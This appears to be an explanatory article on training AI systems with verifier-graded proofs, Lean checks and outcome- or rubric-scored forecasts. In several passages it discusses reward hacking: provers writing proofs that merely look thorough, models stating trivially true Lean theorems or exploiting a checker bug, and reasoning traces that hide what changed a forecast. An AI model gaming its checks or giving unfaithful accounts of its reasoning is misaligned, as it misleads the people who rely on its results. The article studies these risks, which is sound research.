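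Repeated checking can catch flaws that a single check usually misses, if the misses are independent. A verifier that spots a certain flaw only 10% of the time would catch it at least once in 64 tries with probability $1 - 0.9^{64} \approx 99.9\%$. False alarms accumulate too. If each check had a 5% chance of raising one, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time, so the automatic labels need a meta-verifier to dismiss false alarms. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier can't recognize.

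### Competition results and successors

For the hardest competition problems, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
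| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, when the best human contestant got 90.

The expert grades matter because the same model wrote and checked these proofs, so it could have missed the same flaw both times. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its work. This is good evidence that the verifier works, though it covers only 24 problems. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.

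Researchers have since built on the method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a verifier with a meta-verifier's reward, and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. This pipeline substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at judging proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2, then rewards the small model with scores from a 20-billion-parameter grader chosen partly for its speed.

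The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO. A different model audited each proof, and three past medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 received none of the grades while it was working.

It is less clear how well model graders follow the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a grader's verdicts on proofs much more accurate. The researchers suspect that the grader mainly learned to notice signs such as missing justifications and became better calibrated. Changing its instructions could also make it much stricter or more lenient. A prover trained against such a grader might learn to write proofs that look thorough, whether or not they are correct.

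### Proofs that a program can check

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the aim of formal proof is "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". Once someone has fixed the formal statement, a developer can give a reward of 1 if a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, however fluent the argument is. This gives the reasoning a scored outcome, as an answer key does for a final answer.

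*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks as a reward for training provers, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses them to supervise graders of proofs written in ordinary language. The simple version of the reward gives a proof with one missing step the same 0 as nonsense, whereas DeepSeek's experts could give it 0.5.

The guarantee also covers only the statement Lean was given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be zero. That version is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

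That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose someone restricted the theorem to exponents that are both at least 3 and less than 3. No such exponent exists, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. If a model wrote its own statements and earned a reward for each accepted proof, the reward would encourage statements like that.

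Checking the statement can be quick or very slow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that one of OpenAI's results on the Riemann zeta function has a nine-line statement that uses a standard library definition. By contrast, the startup Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof worked, since the theorem would have been false if its list of groups were missing one.

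*Magenta* (2026) uses a model to judge proofs that Lean has accepted. The model compares the formal statement and proof with the original problem and informal solution, and rejects the result if they don't match. Acceptance therefore depends partly on the model's opinion, but Lean has already checked that the formal proof is valid.

Lean's own code has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs might find another.

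### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

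None of the three had been formalized. Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on the wrong sign. The error rate for the roughly 400 papers without Lean code was unknown because nobody had checked them all. Within days OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

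Human referees also miss errors. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it covered more. In November, Xena wrote that nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, but saw no reason to expect the comparison to fail.

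### Valid proofs that are hard to learn from

A referee normally has to understand a proof to check it by hand, so at least a few people could usually learn from a proof that passed. A program can check a proof that nobody understands. Lean, for example, has now checked the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which no person had fully understood. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code. Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

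OpenAI's manuscripts were in ordinary mathematical prose, but theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes an assessment that most or perhaps all of them were hard to read, even for experts. According to the same assessment, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. If a rewrite can make a proof more useful without changing the theorem, validity and usefulness need separate tests. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes, which the original Lean check wouldn't catch.

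Unreadable proofs are harder to build on. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could use them to do many new things, some with practical value. He adds that losing those uses matters less to anyone happy to let AI both understand and apply the ideas. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases and says it will fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that human mathematicians at Axiom write an academic explanation to accompany the formal proofs. Legibility training had tried to make explanation part of the reward by scoring a prover's solutions on whether a weaker model could check them.

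STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the area. The organizers worried about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. They also expected more submissions than reviewers could properly discuss, so they limited each author to five. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, still has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

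Each STOC 2027 submission needs a video, normally 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one author appears and explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so even a paper with a valid proof can be rejected.

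The video must not correct an error in the paper or supply a proof missing from it. This resembles gating, where a good grade for the reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer. The rule limits how much a persuasive speaker can gain from a flawed proof, but reviewers still have to find the flaw.

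## Forecasting models trained on what happened

A proof checker can verify a proof immediately, but a forecast can't be fully checked until the outcome is known. Developers avoid most of the waiting by using questions that have already resolved. They hide everything published after the question's date, let the model reason and state a probability, and reward it according to what happened. The people graded on accuracy in the forecasting tournament learned from their results in much the same way, but they could also think about why they had been wrong, while the model gets only the score.

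### Turning old news into questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An automated pipeline freezes a collection of news articles at some date and writes a yes-or-no question about an event that later news should settle.
2. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the later news and records whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts. The researchers discard any question it can't settle with high confidence.
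3. The model in training gets the question and only the earlier news. It writes four traces, each ending in a probability.
4. A program scores each probability against the outcome and subtracts the average score of the four. Training then makes the better-scoring traces more likely.

Most projects of this kind use the negative Brier score as the reward. *Future-as-Label* uses the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. Both scoring rules are strictly proper, meaning that a model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting its actual probability estimate. Neither score depends on the content of the reasoning trace.

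Keeping outcomes hidden from the model is hard. The events have to postdate its training data, or it may have memorized them. News articles sometimes carry the wrong date, so they can reveal what happened. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose that in June someone collects resolved questions of the form "Will X happen before December?" Such a question can normally have resolved by June only if X happened, so the answer is nearly always yes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment from the same company, therefore tested its model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

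The table shows the main results of *Future-as-Label* on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated questions. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bins of forecasts, between the stated probability and how often the events happened. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
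|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions the Brier score improved by 27% and the calibration error halved. On the generated questions the Brier score improved by 19%. The trained model also beat an untrained model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model barely helped, so the gain didn't come from averaging out noise.

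The untrained model, though, was hardly better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. Some of the improvement could come from learning that most events in such questions don't happen. In a later dataset that the team built by the same procedure, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. If the 500 generated questions had a similar share, always forecasting 28.5% would score about 0.204, nearly as good as the trained model's 0.198. The improvement on questions written by other people is better evidence of forecasting skill, but it comes from a single training run by a company that makes tools for generating this kind of data.

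Training on live events removes the need to hide outcomes from the model, because they haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models forecast 500 events each evening. The system stored the forecasts with their traces, looked up the results the next evening, scored the forecasts with the negative Brier score and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days. Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of the questions because their answers couldn't be retrieved on schedule. The daily cycle also limits the questions to events that resolve within a day, such as the next day's temperature in Dallas.

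### How often the worse forecast wins

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 90%.

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the honest one by 0.08 on 70% of questions but loses by 0.32 on the other 30%, so the honest forecaster has the better expected score.

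The long run is fairly long. The difference between the two penalties averages 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.183. The average over $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $0.183/\sqrt{n}$, so the honest forecaster's lead reaches two standard errors when

$$\sqrt{n} = \frac{2 \times 0.183}{0.04} \approx 9.2, \qquad n \approx 84$$

With only ten questions, the overconfident forecaster would still be ahead about 15% of the time and tied another 23%.

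A training set of several thousand questions is large enough to deal with this overall, but it may be too small for any particular kind of question. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that US presidential elections happen only every four years. At that rate, 84 elections would take more than three centuries.

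One remedy is to reward the model for matching a prediction market's price at the time of the question. In the example above, a price of 60% or 80% would be only ten points from the true probability, while the outcome, 0 or 1, is always at least 30 points away. But prices can be consistently too high or too low, and those errors don't average out. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest relying more on prices when there are few similar questions and more on outcomes when there are many. A model trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market.

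### Three ways to end up overconfident

The simplest mistake is to reward the model only for being on the right side of 50%. A forecast of 51% then gets the same reward as a forecast of 99%, whether right or wrong, so the reward does not discourage overconfidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Adding a Brier penalty to the right-or-wrong reward, as Damani and colleagues did, removes the problem in principle.

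The second hazard affects even a strictly proper reward, and it comes from GRPO's arithmetic. Suppose that the model gives just two responses to the 70% question, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. The 90% forecast is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is

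$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = +0.4$$

and training pushes the model towards it. The honesty of the Brier score depended on the rare losses being four times as large as the wins, and the division makes them equal. Without the division, the 90% forecast gets +0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.02. Training then discourages it, as it should.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what happens in large groups. Let $q_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ the spread of the group's rewards when $k$ happens. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, normalized GRPO pushes the forecast towards

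$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

instead of towards $q_k$. The two agree only if the rewards are equally spread out whatever happens. With the Brier score and forecasts clustered closely around 70%, the spread is 7/3 times as large when the event fails as when it happens. The formula then gives a target of about 84%. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, the target is about 93%, and so on towards certainty. With more than two possible outcomes the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

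Experimental results match the theory. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) created 20 categories of question with known true probabilities and trained a minimal model to choose a forecast between 1% and 99%, using the log score. With normalization, the model learned to forecast 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without normalization. They found a similar gap (0.292 against 0.036) when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of real gene-editing experiments. Accuracy hardly differed in either case, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in an agent that forecasts world events. Normalization worsened both its Brier and log scores, whichever of the two served as the reward, and left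 its accuracy about the same.

The third hazard is training for too long on the same questions. When a model doesn't know the outcome of a question, its best forecast is its honest probability, such as 70%. On a second pass, it may have learned the outcome, and a proper score then rewards it for forecasting 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained on each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. *Future-as-Label* also used each of its 5,120 training questions once.

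Lee and colleagues cite the 2025 experiment when they warn that long training drives forecasts to extremes. But much of the extremity in that experiment seems to have come from the division used in normalization. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly at one of those limits. In one trace, the model wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

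### Five honest rules compared

Once a developer has removed the division, any strictly proper rule should lead to the same forecasts, given unlimited data and perfect optimization. Real training has neither, so the forecasts may differ. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compares five such rules. The team, which included Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the tournament study, trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, changing only the reward, and tested them on 965 later ones.

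The scoring rules differ in which errors they penalize most. When an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets twice the log penalty of a forecast of 10%, but a Brier penalty only about a fifth larger. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of all the forecast probabilities. Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) belong to a family of rules that lets the designer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

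| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

Training with any of the five rewards improved on the untrained model. The log and Brier rewards led to almost equal Brier scores, and the log reward gave the best calibration. Beta(8,8) was clearly the weakest, which makes sense because it changes little between forecasts of 2% and 15%, and most of the events in the questions don't happen.

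The researchers also estimated where the improvement came from. The Brier-trained model improved mainly by gaining information, meaning its forecasts varied more in line with the outcomes. Much of the log-trained model's improvement came from a reduction in noise, the random variation in its forecasts. Averaging several forecasts also removes noise, so someone who can do that might prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone who has to act on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained one.

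The main comparison had only one training run per reward. When the team repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score changed with the seed, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The sevenfold range in response length is striking because no reward depended on length, but with one run each, it's hard to say whether the scoring rules caused it.

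### Training the search as well as the forecast

In these experiments the model forecasts from articles that someone else has chosen, so it can't learn to look for better ones. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) made search part of the training. Their agent, built on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, could search the web, read pages and look up financial data before submitting a probability. They trained it in one pass through 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with a reward of one minus the Brier penalty. Filters blocked prediction-market sites and removed results dated after the cutoff, and another model checked the remaining results for hints of the outcome.

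After training, the agent's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted a forecast nearly every time, up from 79% of the time. The researchers describe the drop in searches as learning discipline about evidence. Part of the drop may just be fewer attempts beyond the limit of three searches per question, which the untrained agent must often have exceeded to average 3.8.

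Afifi and colleagues report that the trained agent beat every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten them all. The market's prices scored 0.189, so the questions were predictable to some extent. When the researchers showed the models those prices, every model moved close to the market and none reliably beat it.

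*ALPHABET* gives stronger evidence that an agent can learn to search better. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to research and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, with a separate reward for each date. On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, its score on the original Brier scale (0 to 2) improved from 0.731 to 0.626. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668, but it also had about a quarter as many forecasting tasks to learn from.

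They then gave the same readers both the articles found by the trained agent and those found by the untrained one, with no further searching allowed. Every reader did slightly better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. That included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, so the articles were more useful in general. The larger gain came from turning evidence into a probability. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. With no articles, it was still ahead by 0.035. More than half of the 0.06 gain may therefore come from better default habits, such as making less confident forecasts when it has little information, and the rest from better use of the articles.

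### What happens to the written reasoning

An outcome reward can credit bad reasoning even more easily in forecasting than in mathematics. One of Afifi and colleagues' published examples asks whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The trained agent searched for his "2024 campaign" position on Iran, found an article from August 2024, and considered how he might act "if elected", although he had been president for well over a year. It forecast 20%. No meeting took place, so the Brier penalty was only 0.04, the same as a careful argument for 20% would have received.

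This problem is worse in forecasting than in mathematics, since a yes-or-no forecast needs only a number on the right side of 50% to score fairly well. Lee and colleagues go too far in thinking it is peculiar to forecasting. They call a right answer without sound reasoning "nearly impossible" in mathematics, but Mang and colleagues found miracle steps there. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk. If an event happened, training reinforces the traces that predicted it, including those with bad arguments given the evidence available at the time. A model could learn to write explanations that fit outcomes instead of weighing evidence. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism, and it should matter less when the model sees many fresh questions, because bad arguments also lead to wrong forecasts.

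Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a trained forecaster's reasoning trace shows what changed its forecast. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, gives a short answer to an open question and states its confidence. They removed one article at a time and compared the results with those from the full set. The stated probability changed by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the trace changed no more than it does between two runs on the same articles, so a reader could not have told from the trace that the missing article mattered.

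That figure is approximate because the researchers measured change by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a short but important edit. They also averaged only three forecasts per version, so some of the five-point shifts may be noise. When they did the opposite and inserted a misleading article, the model disclosed the influence more often. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5%. The citations help anyone auditing the forecast, but they don't stop the false evidence from affecting it.

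The model's internal activity was more informative than its words. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from that activity whether the model's answer was right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When its stated confidence was 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time. The output of a similar probe had a correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for the text. In the 107 silent cases, its output moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time.

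A larger model from the same family mostly had its answer before it reasoned. When it had to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning first raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers tested the traces' faithfulness only on a model already trained in forecasting, so they can't say whether that training caused the silent cases or the model already behaved that way.

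Outcome training visibly damaged the writing in the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues. Without normalization, the forecasts were less extreme, but some traces switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. For a larger run, the researchers also graded the reasoning a little, adding penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for the quality of the explanation.

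### How the models compare with human forecasters

The trained models in these studies are still less accurate than the crowd. In the 2025 experiment, the best 14-billion-parameter system scored 0.190 (lower is better), ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 0.202 but well behind Polymarket's prices at 0.151. In *ALPHABET*, the trained GLM-4.5-Air scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main test (0.626 against 0.624 on the 0-to-2 scale), and both did worse than the crowd on the log score.

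Other systems have done better against people. Sarfati and colleagues cite recent work in which models trained by reinforcement learning rival or surpass human forecasters on prediction markets and open-ended questions. In summer 2024, the best human forecasters still had a clear lead. Lee and colleagues report that they scored 0.096 on ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions and on which lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122, and the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121. These comparisons test finished systems, so they don't show how much of the progress since then came from training on outcomes rather than from stronger underlying models or better search.

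## Forecasting models trained on graded reasoning

When forecasts are rewarded by their outcomes, any single score depends heavily on luck, and a question about a distant event may not resolve for years. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training an agent called DeepForecaster on another model's grades for its research and reasoning instead of on outcomes. Its forecasts improved, but it's hard to tell how much the grades contributed.

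### Research in segments

DeepForecaster is built on Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It can search the web and read pages before it gives a probability. Agents like this usually keep everything they find in one record, which fills up with old and repeated search results. Chai and colleagues gave DeepForecaster a notebook. When the agent finishes a line of inquiry, it writes down its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, a summary of its searches, and what to look into next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the notebook. Each notebook entry ends a segment, and the grader scores every segment separately.

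The researchers first trained the model to imitate 4,730 example segments. Another language model, GLM-5.2, had screened these for invented facts and claims that contradicted the retrieved evidence. They then used reinforcement learning on 680 questions, with GLM-5.2 as the grader. None of the questions had resolved at the time, so the answers were not available to either model.

### Fifteen criteria and a penalty

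The rubric is called SEIPH, after its five dimensions. Each has three criteria, which the grader scores 0, 1 or 2.

| Dimension | What earns high marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, covering the main unknowns, stopping when results repeat |
| Evidence | Using identifiable sources, checking that they are current and on the exact question, not counting copied reports twice |
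| Inference | Separating facts from guesses, considering other scenarios, explaining how the evidence could lead to the outcome |
| Probability | Favoring the option the evidence favors, starting from a base rate or market price, updating in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeping the notebook accurate, preserving conflicting evidence, leaving the next segment what it needs |

The reward is the total divided by the maximum of 30, or −1 if the segment contains any critical violation. The critical violations are inventing a fact, distorting the notebook, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities.

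One published example asks whether the food company Campbell's will report adjusted earnings above $0.39 per share. Imagine a segment that searches for the right figures but repeats one query (5 out of 6). It names its sources but treats two articles about the same analyst estimate as independent (4). It barely considers why earnings might disappoint (4), and it gives 65% without a clear starting point (4). Its notebook entry is faultless (6). The reward is

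$$\frac{5+4+4+4+6}{30} = \frac{23}{30} \approx 0.77$$

If the notebook also quoted an analyst who appears in none of the sources, the reward would be −1, however good the rest was.

A penalty this large can outweigh the other grades. Suppose GRPO compares four segments with rewards of 0.77, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.63. The 0.63 segment gets an advantage of −1.41, so training discourages it. If one of the 0.70 segments had contained an invented fact, the 0.63 segment would get +0.48, and training would encourage it.

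The grader was instructed not to reward length or the number of searches, but the agent's responses still grew during reinforcement learning, from an average of 41,400 tokens to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. The extra text may have been useful thinking, but the GRPO version, which wrote more, had worse Brier scores than the PPO version.

### What the grades added

The table shows Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. ForecastBench had 229 resolved questions, and the Polymarket test had 126. The two Polymarket figures for the versions trained without segments are calculated from the published differences between their scores and the market's.

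| Training | Setup | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One long record | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| PPO | One long record | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| GRPO | One long record | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| None | Segments | – | 0.193 |
| Imitation | Segments | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Imitation, then PPO | Segments | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | Segments | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | – | – | 0.134 |

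PPO gained almost nothing on ForecastBench and did worse than the untrained model on Polymarket when the whole record received a single grade, but it produced the best model in the study when each segment was graded. Chai and colleagues conclude that segments make rubric rewards effective by giving more detailed feedback. That fits the PPO results, but GRPO did nearly as well without segments. The segmented versions also had imitation training first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the segments.

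The grades contributed more to the improvement on ForecastBench than on Polymarket. PPO accounts for 0.041 of the total improvement of 0.047 on ForecastBench, but only 0.015 of 0.074 on Polymarket, where the rest came from the notebook and the imitation training.

Sampling error may explain some of this disagreement. If the difference between two models' penalties has a standard deviation of about 0.18 across questions, as in the earlier example of luck in forecasting, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.012 on 229 questions and 0.016 on 126. PPO's gain over imitation is then more than three standard errors on ForecastBench but less than one on Polymarket. The real uncertainty is larger if the questions are related.

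The PPO version gave better probabilities than the imitation version but did not pick the right side more often. On Polymarket, it was right on one question fewer, and on multiple-choice questions from a third test, FutureX, the two were practically tied. All 26 of the PPO version's most confident Polymarket forecasts (90% or more) were correct. This is encouraging, but a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would get all 26 right in about a quarter of such samples.

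DeepForecaster also beat several much larger models, including GPT-5.5 by 0.184 to 0.151 on ForecastBench, but those models didn't have the notebook, and GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort. On Polymarket, DeepForecaster beat its own grader, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174, also without the notebook.

A bigger complication is that the agents could look up market prices, and the rubric rewards using them as a starting point. One question asked whether a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". The GRPO version began at 4% because the word is rare. It raised its forecast to 95% after finding that a central character was half leprechaun and that "yes" had a high price on Polymarket. A character did say the word. This was sensible research, but an agent that copied the final market price would have scored 0.134, better than any model in the study. Some of the improvement may therefore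 come from learning to find and rely on prices.

The study's main limitation for comparing the two kinds of reward is that Chai and colleagues didn't also train a model on outcomes in the same setup. Their results show that rewarding judged quality can accompany better forecasts, but not that it works better than rewarding scored accuracy. Their test questions also resolved within about two weeks, so the study doesn't test the method on questions that take longer to resolve, where it would be most useful.

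### Flawed reasoning that did no visible harm

To justify grading the reasoning, Chai and colleagues examined 150 research records from existing agents, five for each of 30 Polymarket questions. They looked for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% about as often when the records contained errors as when they didn't. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning.

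The sample is too small to support such a strong conclusion. If half the records had errors and about 75% of all forecasts were right, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between records with and without errors would be about ±14 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because five agents answering the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Errors could lower accuracy by ten points without this check detecting it.

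If the finding is correct, it also undermines the case for rewarding the reasoning, because removing errors that don't affect the forecast would make the research tidier but the forecasts no more accurate. However, the check may have missed some effects of these errors, since it counted only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. An agent that overstates its evidence might forecast 95% when it should forecast 75%, which would leave it right just as often but with a worse Brier score. That would fit DeepForecaster's results, where PPO improved the probabilities without improving the picks.

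### Trading noise for bias

Chai and colleagues also prove when a grade is a better training signal than an outcome. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, if the final reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty, the expected reward is 0.79 for a forecast of 70% and 0.75 for one of 90%. But whenever the event happens, an outcome reward is higher for the 90% forecast. A perfect grader would give each forecast its expected reward regardless of how the event turned out, so it would always favor the 70% forecast and would avoid the overconfidence that GRPO's division can cause.

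For a segment of research, the ideal grade is the change in the expected final reward:

$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k$$

where $V_k$ is the expected reward given what is known before segment $k$, and $V_{k+1}$ is the expected reward after it. Research that raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.79 earns 0.04. The proof shows that this grade pushes the model in the same direction on average as the outcome would, with less noise. This resembles the step rewards in mathematics that measure the change in the chance of a right answer.

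Any other grade can introduce bias. If a grader favors confidence and overscores the 90% forecast by 0.05, that forecast gets 0.80 and beats the honest 70% forecast. The researchers show that an imperfect grade still gives a more accurate signal if its error is smaller than the noise it removes. The outcome reward for the 70% forecast has a standard deviation of 0.18, so on a single question even a fairly poor grader could be more informative. But averaging over many questions reduces the noise without reducing a consistent bias. After 100 similar questions, the noise is down to 0.018, while the grader's bias is still 0.05.

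The theorem concerns the contribution of one segment to one update, where grades have the greatest advantage. It also describes a different grader from the one in the experiment. To know the expected reward, a grader would have to forecast the event well, but the instructions forbid GLM-5.2 from making its own forecast. A careful search that finds nothing can also receive high SEIPH marks without changing the expected reward. The researchers call the ideal grade a theoretical target and don't claim that SEIPH reaches it.

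### Checking the reasoning against hindsight

Another way to evaluate reasoning is to wait for the outcome, work out what led to it, and check how much of that the forecaster had identified. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 345 resolved questions. Each agent works at a simulated past date and sees only articles published before that date. In some versions, the agent also draws a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome.

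The test gives three scores. The first is for the forecast. The second is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a reference collection, which a model assembled after the event to explain what happened. The third is the share of the five most important events in a reference graph that also appear in the agent's graph, with dates no more than a week off.

The forecast score alone can be badly misleading. Without search, GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of questions, but its accuracy fell to 52.7% when Chi and colleagues removed questions that opened before the model's training data ended. Much of its apparent skill may have come from remembering its training data.

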